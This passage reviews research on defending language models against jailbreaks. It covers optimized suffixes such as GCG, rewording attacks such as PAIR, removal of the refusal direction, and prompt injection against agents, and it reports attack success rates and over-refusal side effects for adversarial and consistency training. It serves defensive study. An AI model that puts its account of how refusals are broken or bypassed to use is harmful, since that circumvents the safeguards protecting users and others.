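The "at least one attack" row counts a request as broken if the plain request or any attack in the study got a harmful answer. The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT in that row, which differs from the table by one request.

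R2D2 stopped GCG but not PAP, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. Each left 77.5% of requests open to at least one attack. Training on paraphrases also protected Zephyr against TAP and PAIR, which reword the request too. Over-refusal cannot explain this, because the model still answered 94.0% of the XSTest requests. The same training gave little protection to the larger Qwen2.5 32B, which still gave harmful answers to 80.0% of requests under TAP (down from 87.5%) and 92.5% under PAIR (down from 97.5%).

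MixAT did much better on attacks not used in its training. TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN never succeeded against Zephyr, and GCG succeeded on only five of the 40 requests. For Qwen2.5 32B, at least one attack succeeded on only 7.5% of the requests. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training removed most of Zephyr's remaining vulnerability, but it increased the training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16.

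MixAT training again led to over-refusal. Its version of Zephyr refused about a quarter of the XSTest requests, and its versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B refused more than half. The effect could also be turned up or down after training by scaling the changes to the weights. Scaling them beyond their original strength lowered the ASR further, but the models began refusing too much to be useful.

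The combined measure is stricter than any single ASR. But the success rates of existing attacks still tend to understate the risk, because people who know how a defense works can design a new attack around it.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why protection fails to transfer to new attacks. Training minimizes the model's average loss over a fixed set of harmful requests, whereas the loss that matters is over every harmful request someone might send. The inner search makes the model robust to variations close to each training request. But a translation, or the same request in the past tense, can lie far outside the range of the search, so the model can fail on changes that take an attacker no effort. The paper proposes distributional adversarial training, which replaces the fixed set with a generative model that produces much more varied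 prompts.

### Whether a suffix works on another model

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimized on open models also worked on other models, including commercial ones. If this were generally true, anyone could attack a closed model with suffixes from an open one, and developers could share one collection of training suffixes. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested the claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests for up to 24 hours and measured how much it raised the attack success rate compared with the same requests without a suffix.

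Suffixes worked on some other models but failed on many. Transfer was worst for the six models whose developers had used preference optimization for safety, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. On average, suffixes optimized on the three combinations of source models used by Zou and colleagues barely raised the ASR of any of these six. Suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did not work on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced much of the earlier result with the earlier methods, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They attribute their different conclusion mainly to testing a wider range of models.

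They then attacked models directly. Some of the models had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on examples, and several of these refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-optimized models did. But 100 steps of GCG raised the ASR of the fine-tuned models by at least 40 points, and did not raise that of Llama 2 7B or Starling. One of the fine-tuned models had trained on the refusals from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which SafeStyle also uses, so there is reason to doubt that SafeStyle would stop an optimized suffix.

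The two groups in this comparison also differ in the amount and quality of their safety training, and human testers had tried extensively to break several of the preference-optimized models. The comparison therefore does not show that preference optimization caused the difference. In their only controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same dataset with ordinary fine-tuning and with preference optimization. Suffixes broke both versions equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data insufficient to show a benefit, which may be right.

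Models can also resist one suffix that must work on 25 requests more easily than a new suffix for every request. In the HarmBench tests, GCG fitted a separate suffix to each request and succeeded 32.5% of the time against Llama 2 7B. Meade and colleagues fitted shared suffixes to the 13B version, but these raised its ASR by an average of only four percentage points.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking but distinct from it. They used a small Qwen model to generate GCG strings, then hid commands with these strings in content that AI agents read. The commands succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models.

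Poor transfer makes a closed model harder to attack. It also means that a developer cannot rely on suffixes found on someone else's model and has to run the inner search on its own model.

### Training on one feature and testing on another

Zhao and colleagues found suffixes that impose different styles, such as lists, BASIC code and repeated phrases. Developers need to know whether training on suffixes with one of these features protects against suffixes with another. If it does, a modest amount of training could cover features nobody has thought of, and developers wouldn't have to find every dangerous feature first.

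None of the studies above directly tests whether protection extends from one feature to another. They vary the suffix length, the search method or the type of attack, and none records which features the training suffixes carried. When training on GCG suffixes also stops AutoPrompt or AmpleGCG, the protection may extend across features, or all three methods may produce suffixes with the same feature. The second explanation is plausible because the methods target similar answers, and one of Zhao and colleagues' jailbreak suffixes produced bullet points without being designed to.

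A direct test could use Zhao and colleagues' method of making suffixes:

1. Fit many suffixes that impose lists and many that impose BASIC code. Add them to harmless prompts to confirm that each produces its style, and keep only those that also break refusal.
2. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with some of the list suffixes attached, and to go on answering harmless requests with the same suffixes in list form.
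3. Attack the trained model with list suffixes that it has not seen and with the BASIC suffixes.
4. Fit new suffixes of both kinds to the trained model and attack it again, because the old ones may fail simply because its weights have changed.

Without the second step, a model could learn to refuse any prompt that ends in a strange string. It would then appear protected against every feature, but the protection would fail if someone asked for a list in plain words.

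The result could be expressed as a ratio:

T = (fall in ASR for BASIC suffixes) ÷ (fall in ASR for unseen list suffixes)

Suppose both kinds of suffix start with a 90% success rate, and training lowers it to 10% for list suffixes and 70% for BASIC suffixes. T is then 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, so a quarter of the protection carried over. A value near 1 would mean the model had learned something general about harmful requests, while a value near 0 would mean it had learned to treat lists as a sign of harm. The researchers would need to repeat the test with the two styles swapped and with a third style, since some features may be more alike than others.

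Even a model with a high value of T could still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. All the attacks in these evaluations work through the prompt, but a model can also learn a dominant feature from harmless fine-tuning data. A developer could test for this by fine-tuning the adversarially trained model on Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset and counting how many harmful requests it still refuses.

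## Adversarial training on internal states instead of suffixes

Searching for suffixes takes most of the compute in adversarial training, and the trained model can still fail against attacks that work differently. Both problems would shrink if many attacks had the same effect on a model's hidden states. Developers could then produce that effect without searching for strings and train the model to refuse anyway. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) does this by deleting one direction from the hidden states during training. It made three open models much harder to jailbreak. However, harmless data may weaken refusal through a different direction, which ReFAT leaves in place.

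### One direction behind many suffixes

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the hidden states. Subtracting this refusal direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction explains why a suffix optimized for one request often works on others.

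They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. For every combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt:

push = ⟨h(request), v⟩ − ⟨h(request + suffix), v⟩

where v is the refusal direction. A positive push means that the suffix moved the hidden state away from refusal.

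Suffixes with a larger push transferred better in all four models. With the other measured factors at their average values, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen2.5 3B, 31 for Vicuna 13B and 37 for Llama 2 7B, but by less than 3 for Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly. Movement perpendicular to the refusal direction helped transfer in two models and hindered it in the other two. Together, the push, the perpendicular movement and the request's initial alignment with the refusal direction accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in three models, but only 19% in Llama 3.2.

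These are correlations, but the researchers also changed GCG to favor a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but favoring the push too strongly lowered the share below its original level. This is modest evidence that the push itself helps.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in attacks that use no suffix. The researchers attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. On average, successful attacks of all four kinds moved the hidden states away from refusal, far more consistently than chance would explain. When they reset the states along the refusal direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

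Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks share a "universal mechanism", but resetting the refusal direction does not prove this. Adding that direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block an attack that worked in some other way.

### Removing the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues call the direction the refusal feature and compute it separately at each layer:

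r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the request. For their analysis, they used 500 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the formula for removing the feature is

h′ = h − ⟨h, r̂⟩ r̂ + m r̂

where m is the average of ⟨h, r̂⟩ over harmless requests. The subtraction deletes everything that h contains along the direction, and the last term puts back the amount typical of a harmless request.

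For example, suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a harmful request has the hidden state (5, 5) and m = 2. The component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the subtraction takes away (4.2, 5.6) and the last term adds (1.2, 1.6). The result is (2, 1), whose component along r̂ is 2, the average for harmless requests. Its component perpendicular to r̂ is still 1.

The last term matters because harmless requests are not always near zero along the direction. In early tests, the models performed much worse without it. The researchers still dropped it during training because it slowed training and barely improved the results.

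They also argue that removing the feature approximates the most damaging change an attacker could make to the hidden states. To test this, they compared the feature with 99 random directions of the same length, and the features from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak test, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have much to do with refusal.

### Training the model to refuse without it

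ReFAT fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of the cases, chosen at random, it removes the refusal feature from roughly the last three quarters of the layers while the model processes the request. The model must then produce the refusal without its clearest internal sign of harm, so it has to learn to use other signs. The loss, averaged over the examples, is

−p · log P(refusal | request, feature removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | request) − log P(answer | harmless request)

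with p = 0.5. As in R2D2, the last term covers ordinary requests. Once training ends, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The feature shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds only about half a forward pass per training example and requires no gradient search. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless questions from XSTest. The researchers trained for one epoch because further epochs tended to raise the attack success rate (ASR).

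The researchers tested the models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench and averaged the verdicts of three classifiers. The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with R2D2. The last column gives the ASR when they removed the refusal feature from the finished model, an attack that requires access to its weights.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Human jailbreaks | Feature removed |
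|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals only | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
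| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 61.4% | 38.4% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 7B | Refusals only | 54.7% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

Refusal training alone hardly affected GCG's success rate, so ReFAT's protection against GCG must come from removing the feature. ReFAT also cut PAIR's success rate by more than 60% in all three models, although PAIR uses no suffix. Scores for general knowledge and conversation stayed close to those of the original models.

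The undefended Llama 3 still refused nearly half of the requests after the researchers removed its refusal feature, so its refusals must depend on more than that one feature.

The advantage over R2D2 is less certain. GCG succeeded on 22.5% and 22.7% of requests against the R2D2 models that Yu and colleagues trained, compared with 5.5% in the original R2D2 experiment. They started from different models and used the default settings, which may not have suited those models.

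ReFAT takes much less compute than R2D2. For each training example, ReFAT needs about 2.5 forward and backward passes in total, while R2D2 needs 2,572, about 1,000 times as many. The paper gives a ratio of 1,700, which matches the ratio for forward passes alone.

### Doubts about over-refusal

On XSTest, the ReFAT versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma answered 97.6%, 88.4% and 88.7% of harmless requests, compared with 97.2%, 92.4% and 89.2% before training. These small changes may understate the effect on over-refusal more generally, because the models had trained on 150 XSTest questions and the researchers tested them on 100 others from the same set.

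The measurement may also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues report that another group's Llama 3 model answered 98.0% of the requests, while *MixAT* gives 63.6% for what appears to be the same model. Yu and colleagues got their figures from classifiers built to detect harmful answers, and these may be poor at telling whether a model answered a harmless question. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that ReFAT avoids over-refusal.

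### Searching the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) searches for a damaging perturbation instead of computing one in advance. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) add a small vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. They adjust these vectors over ten gradient steps to make a harmful answer more probable, keeping their length within a limit ε, and then train the model to refuse the perturbed request. The perturbed embeddings usually correspond to no text, but the search takes about 128 times fewer passes per example than R2D2's. A variant of the training without perturbations gave no protection.

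Training against these perturbations also protects against GCG, but less well against attacks that reword the request. In *MixAT*'s tests of Zephyr 7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 85.0% to 12.5% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 55.0%. At least one attack still succeeded on 67.5% of requests for Zephyr and 82.5% for each of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each of the three models also refused at least half of the harmless XSTest requests.

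Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why perturbing embeddings helps against strings of tokens. They extend the simplified regression model from the earlier work on short suffixes. The part of their upper limit on the error that depends on the attack and on training is proportional to

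(1 + Mρ² ÷ N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ ÷ (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where M of the N examples in the input are corrupted by up to ρ, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε in training lowers this limit.

The same formulas suggest a drawback. If the embedding matrix stays fixed, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, so the model becomes robust partly by responding less to its input. The closest equivalent in a chat model would be refusing or giving evasive answers more often.

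Their experiments on six chat models did show worse performance on ordinary instructions, though they don't test this explanation. For Mistral 7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5 7B kept more of its win rate, which fell from 91.1% to 77.1%, while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%.

Fu and Wang also propose a version of CAT that penalizes uneven singular values. It raised Vicuna's win rate from 36.7% with CAT to 65.1%, and Mistral's to 29.1%, but attacks succeeded slightly more often in most tests of those two models. It lowered Llama 3.1's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%. The new version also gave the safety part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which could by itself explain the gains in win rate. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

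### Searching the hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) does a similar search deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the request's hidden states at four layers spread through the network, choosing the perturbations that make a harmful answer most probable. They expect this to work better than perturbing embeddings because hidden states represent features more abstractly. ReFAT also changes hidden states, but only along the refusal direction, whereas LAT can change them in any direction, up to a size limit.

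Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding perturbations and refusal training. In Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the combination cut it to 0.9%. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combination lowered it to 3.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, but the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently. The combination took nine times as much compute as refusal training, whereas R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much in the same study's tests on Llama 2.

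Later tests of LAT in *MixAT* were less favorable. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests against the released Llama 3 model trained with LAT, compared with 90.0% for the original model. When *MixAT* repeated the training with the published code, the figure was 67.5%. On Zephyr, one version of LAT left 97.5% of requests open to at least one attack. Another lowered this to 52.5%, but the model's score on easy science questions dropped from 81.0% to 31.7%. The method therefore seems hard to tune, at least for models its developers didn't use.

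Yu and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3. Their LAT model was the one released by Sheshadri and colleagues.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Feature removed | Passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 22 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 2.5 |

No method was best against every attack. ReFAT's lead in the third column is unsurprising, because the model trained on that same change. The weak results for CAT and LAT are more informative, because their searches could in principle push a model away from refusal along any direction, yet the models still complied far more often when the researchers removed this one.

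*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes token-level attacks as often impractical during training because they require too much computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents continuous perturbations as the way to reduce that computation.

### Whether the training covers a harmless list

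A suffix that makes the model answer in numbered lists might increase compliance without weakening the model's recognition of harm.

The refusal feature is essentially the harm recognition direction from the June *DataShield* paper with its sign reversed. In the middle layers of Llama 3, that direction was almost perpendicular to the compliance direction, and harmless fine-tuning acted mostly along the compliance direction. If list suffixes also act along the compliance direction, ReFAT removes the wrong feature.

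Suppose that a suffix adds a push of size a along a compliance direction c, which is perpendicular to r̂. Removing the refusal feature, without the term that ReFAT drops in training, gives

(h + a·c) − ⟨h + a·c, r̂⟩ r̂ = (h − ⟨h, r̂⟩ r̂) + a·c

The full push a·c remains. ReFAT trains the model to refuse from the state in brackets, but not while something also pushes it to comply. The training could still help if the model learns to refuse strongly enough to outweigh a moderate push. CAT and LAT are more likely to cover this case because their searches can find a push towards compliance if it fits within the size limit.

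The closest evidence comes from GCG attacks that still worked on Llama 3 after ReFAT training. Yu and colleagues noticed that these attacks often changed the language or tone of the answer. In one printed example the model answered in Italian, and in another it used very casual English, both of which are harmless in themselves. The researchers suggest computing the refusal feature from more varied requests. This would help if the feature is unreliable outside standard English, but it would help less if the language or tone acts through a different direction.

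In another example, by contrast, the ReFAT model with its refusal feature removed began its answer in a cheerful tone, then refused and gave its reasons in a numbered list. The model could evidently combine these features with a refusal. But it produced the list on its own, and a single answer does not show that it would resist a suffix designed to impose one.

Adversarial training can also teach a model to refuse requests because of a harmless feature. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a harmful request that began "Could you please". They saw the same pattern when chatting with their own models. HarmBench and AdvBench phrase most of their harmful requests as commands, so a model trained on them can learn to refuse commands instead of harmful content. Replacing suffixes with perturbations of internal states doesn't solve this, because the wording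 of the training requests stays the same.

None of the ReFAT, CAT and LAT experiments described here used a suffix fitted to a list format. Zhao and colleagues' suffixes for Llama 2 would make a good test, because only the list suffix broke refusal. Researchers could measure how far each suffix moves the hidden states along the refusal and compliance directions. If the list suffix acts mainly through the refusal direction, ReFAT should offer some protection. If it acts mainly through the compliance direction, developers could train the model to refuse even when that direction is added to its hidden states, using about as much compute as ReFAT.

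## Teaching a model to discount what does not depend on the request

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests during an attack, but it doesn't specify how the model should treat harmless features in the attack. Many users want numbered lists, for example, so an added string or a learned style may change how a model answers, but it should not change whether the model answers. The table shows this for a cue that calls for a list, such as an instruction or a suffix.

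| Request | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as ways to save water | An answer in any suitable form | An answer as a numbered list |
| Harmful, such as ways to defraud pensioners | A refusal | A refusal, in prose or as a list |

If x is the request and c is the cue, the goal is

P(model answers | x + c) = P(model answers | x)

for every request. A stricter goal, full invariance, would require every possible response to be equally probable with and without the cue. That would be wrong, because the model would then ignore harmless users who ask for a list.

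The goal applies only to cues that reveal nothing about what the user wants. A user who says they are writing a leaflet to warn pensioners about fraud has given a reason that may change the right response. Asking for a list or adding a meaningless string gives no such reason.

### Two versions of consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind conducted the main study of its use against jailbreaks, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They used pairs of prompts, in which the clean prompt is a plain request and the wrapped prompt is the same request with jailbreak text added. The method also reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, in most of their models.

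Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's output. The model answers the clean prompt before training starts, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give that same response, y, to the wrapped prompt. The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning:

−log p(y | wrapped prompt)

If the model refuses the clean request, the training target y is that refusal in the model's own words. BCT therefore needs no outside source of responses, whereas SafeStyle used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write its refusals in a matching style. Irpan and colleagues argue that responses from outside sources become outdated when the developer's rules change and can teach a newer model the habits of a weaker one.

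Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on hidden states. If h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model, the loss is

average over tokens t and layers l of ‖h(wrapped)ₜ,ₗ − h₀(clean)ₜ,ₗ‖²

Only the first term changes during training, so the wrapped prompt's states move towards those of the clean prompt. Training on all the tokens made the models unstable, so the researchers used only the matching tokens at the end of both prompts. If the jailbreak text comes before the request, these include the request. If a string follows the request, only the few markers that close the user's turn match, so ACT trains on the fewest tokens when the jailbreak is a suffix. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but report that ACT still reduced such jailbreaks.

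Before training with this loss, they tested the idea by copying the clean prompt's hidden states into the model as it processed the wrapped prompt. On multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without copying. When they copied the states of a single middle layer, it did so only 65% of the time.

### Jailbreak results on five Google models

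For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers wrapped HarmBench requests by asking for role-play, adding adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Consistency training trains the model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, so without this filter, a model that answers a harmful request could learn to answer it more consistently.

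They trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off. They applied jailbreaks to the harmful requests in ClearHarm. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and the right-hand columns show how many of these each model answered.

| Model | ClearHarm ASR, original | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
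| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT in every model. On WildguardTest, a set of human-labeled jailbreak attempts, the attack success rate across the five models was 8.4% to 20.3% with BCT, compared with 21.9% to 43.2% with ACT.

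However, after BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, and it answered 77.9% of the XSTest questions, down from 89.5%. ACT's side effects were much smaller, though it also lowered Gemini's XSTest score, to 81.4%. With 86 XSTest questions and 105 from WildJailbreak, differences of a few points could easily be chance, but BCT's effect on Gemini is too large for that.

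The judge was another Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and its verdicts were less reliable on harmless requests than on harmful ones. The researchers checked cases where the judge had given two similar models different verdicts. These cases are harder than average. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of its verdicts about harmful answers and 79% of its verdicts about refusals of harmless requests.

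It is hard to tell how far the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. The test requests came from different datasets, but the researchers describe the test jailbreaks as a mix of seen and unseen ones and don't report results for the two groups separately. They also don't specify what kind of adversarial suffixes they trained on, so the results can't show whether either method would stop GCG.

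### What the training pairs leave out

BCT's effect on harmless requests follows from its training data. Every pair in the jailbreak experiments came from a harmful request and ended in a refusal, so a model could fit them all by refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues did not try to prevent over-refusal because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding harmless examples would reduce it. They also chose the final models by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some other training settings for Gemini reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

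ACT trains on the same pairs, yet the Gemma models kept answering harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts in a way that misses many jailbreaks but rarely flags harmless prompts.

In one example, a prompt tells Gemini to play a boastful genius who never declines a question, then asks how to extract an illegal drug ingredient. After BCT, the model gives a standard refusal. After ACT, it keeps up the boastful voice but withholds the instructions and warns of the dangers. The ACT reply comes close to the goal for harmful requests with a cue, because the role-play affects only the style of the reply and doesn't get the model to help. ACT gave replies of this kind more often than BCT. One reason may be that BCT trains the model on the exact words of a plain refusal, whereas ACT constrains only the last tokens of the prompt and leaves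 the wording free.

The two losses also change the model in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT against sycophancy moved the hidden states of clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Training with ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. For Gemini, combining them gave an average ASR of 6.6% over the two jailbreak tests, no better than the 5.7% for BCT alone.

### Attackers trained against the defense

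In 2026, two groups that shared members at New York University tested consistency training against attackers that adapt to the defended model. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as the attacker, rewarding it whenever one of its rewritten requests got a harmful answer.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares ACT and BCT on five models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model was trained on about 100 harmful requests paired with rewritten versions, most of them from PAIR. The attacker succeeded nearly every time against the original models. ACT cut the success rate to near zero in three of the five. BCT reduced it less reliably, though the two methods did about equally well on OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. Irpan and colleagues found the opposite ranking,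 but they used different models and attacks. The methods also differ in what they train on, since BCT uses whole chains of reasoning while ACT's loss covers only about six tokens at the end of the prompt.

In their prompt injection tests, whether BCT or ACT defended better depended on the attack. On one set of fixed attacks, injected commands succeeded 4.4% of the time against GPT-oss-20B after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. Attackers trained against each version succeeded 57.4% of the time after BCT and 37.0% after ACT.

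Shah and colleagues also added a loss that keeps the model's behavior on ordinary Alpaca prompts the same as before training. General knowledge scores stayed within a few points of the original models'. But the added pairs protect only harmless requests without any wrapping, and the cell of the table most at risk is harmless requests with a cue.

BCT's fixed targets may be another weakness. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training write its own response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that response as if it were replying to the clean prompt. The loss for one token is

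log p(token | wrapped prompt) − log p₀(token | clean prompt)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Suppose the model in training begins its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure" with probability 0.6, and the original model would begin that way with probability 0.01 on the plain request. The loss for that token is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes such openings less likely.

On new requests rewritten by PAIR, this method and BCT both held the ASR to 4% or less in three models, compared with 32% to 38% before training. Against the trained attacker, the new method kept the ASR near zero, but its lead over BCT could be small because the paper gives three different figures for BCT. The results section gives an average ASR of 5%, the abstract implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%, probably by confusing the attack's success rate with the defense's. BCT's damage to usefulness is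 clearer. After jailbreak training with BCT, GPT-oss-20B's accuracy fell to single digits on all three tests of reasoning, math and instruction following, while the new method preserved much more of it.

Both groups used attacks that reword the request in ordinary language. Neither training set contained optimized suffixes, and the methods have not been tested against GCG.

### When one kind of consistency undoes another

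Training a model to keep a steady tone can also change whether it answers harmful requests. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied BCT to Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound distressed after users repeatedly reject its answers. They trained it to give the calm replies it would have given without the rejections. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but its ASR on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. The training data did not separate how to answer from whether to answer, so training on tone also affected refusals.

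The same experiments cast some doubt on how reliably BCT stops jailbreaks. After Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks, its ASR on ClearHarm was 51%, slightly above the untrained model's 49%. Irpan and colleagues had reduced the same model's ASR on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% with BCT. The two teams probably used different jailbreaks and training settings, so the results aren't directly comparable, but BCT's effect seems to depend heavily on such choices.

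Gautam and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. These attacks resemble the harmless training answers that start with "1." in He and colleagues' experiments. BCT eliminated the extra harmful answers that such openings produced. Methods that compare hidden states over the prompt had almost nothing to train on, because the prompt was the same with and without the attack. They would have the same problem with a style learned from fine-tuning data, since the style is in the weights and the prompt contains no cue to remove.

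### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting deals with unwanted traits in fine-tuning data. A developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait to each training prompt, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is in use. Two teams published the idea in October 2025 in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

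As with SafeStyle's added refusals, the push from a training token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it, so the model learns little from tokens it expects. If a training answer is in Spanish and the question is in English, the model might give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.02, for a push of 0.98. If the prompt also tells the model to speak Spanish, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. Training with that instruction therefore does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, since prompts that did not describe the trait had little effect.

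One experiment applied the method to two harmless styles at once, using math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters as training data. Qwen2.5 7B learned both habits and used them on unrelated questions. But when the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model answered new questions in capitalized English 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the system prompt, although the data contained no English answers. When the prompts asked for capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but asking for Spanish also weakened its habit of using capitals.

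Wichers and colleagues tested a case closer to a dominant feature. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. The model could predict these scores by checking for ambiance and ignoring the rest of the review. The test data reversed this relationship. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Naming a different feature, such as food, worked much worse.

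### Whether it could work for a harmless list

A developer could try this on Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset by adding to every question an instruction to answer in a numbered list. The Spanish experiment suggests that the model would pick up less of a general habit of writing lists. If that habit overrides refusal, the model should refuse more plain harmful requests than it would if trained without the instruction. Neither team tested this.

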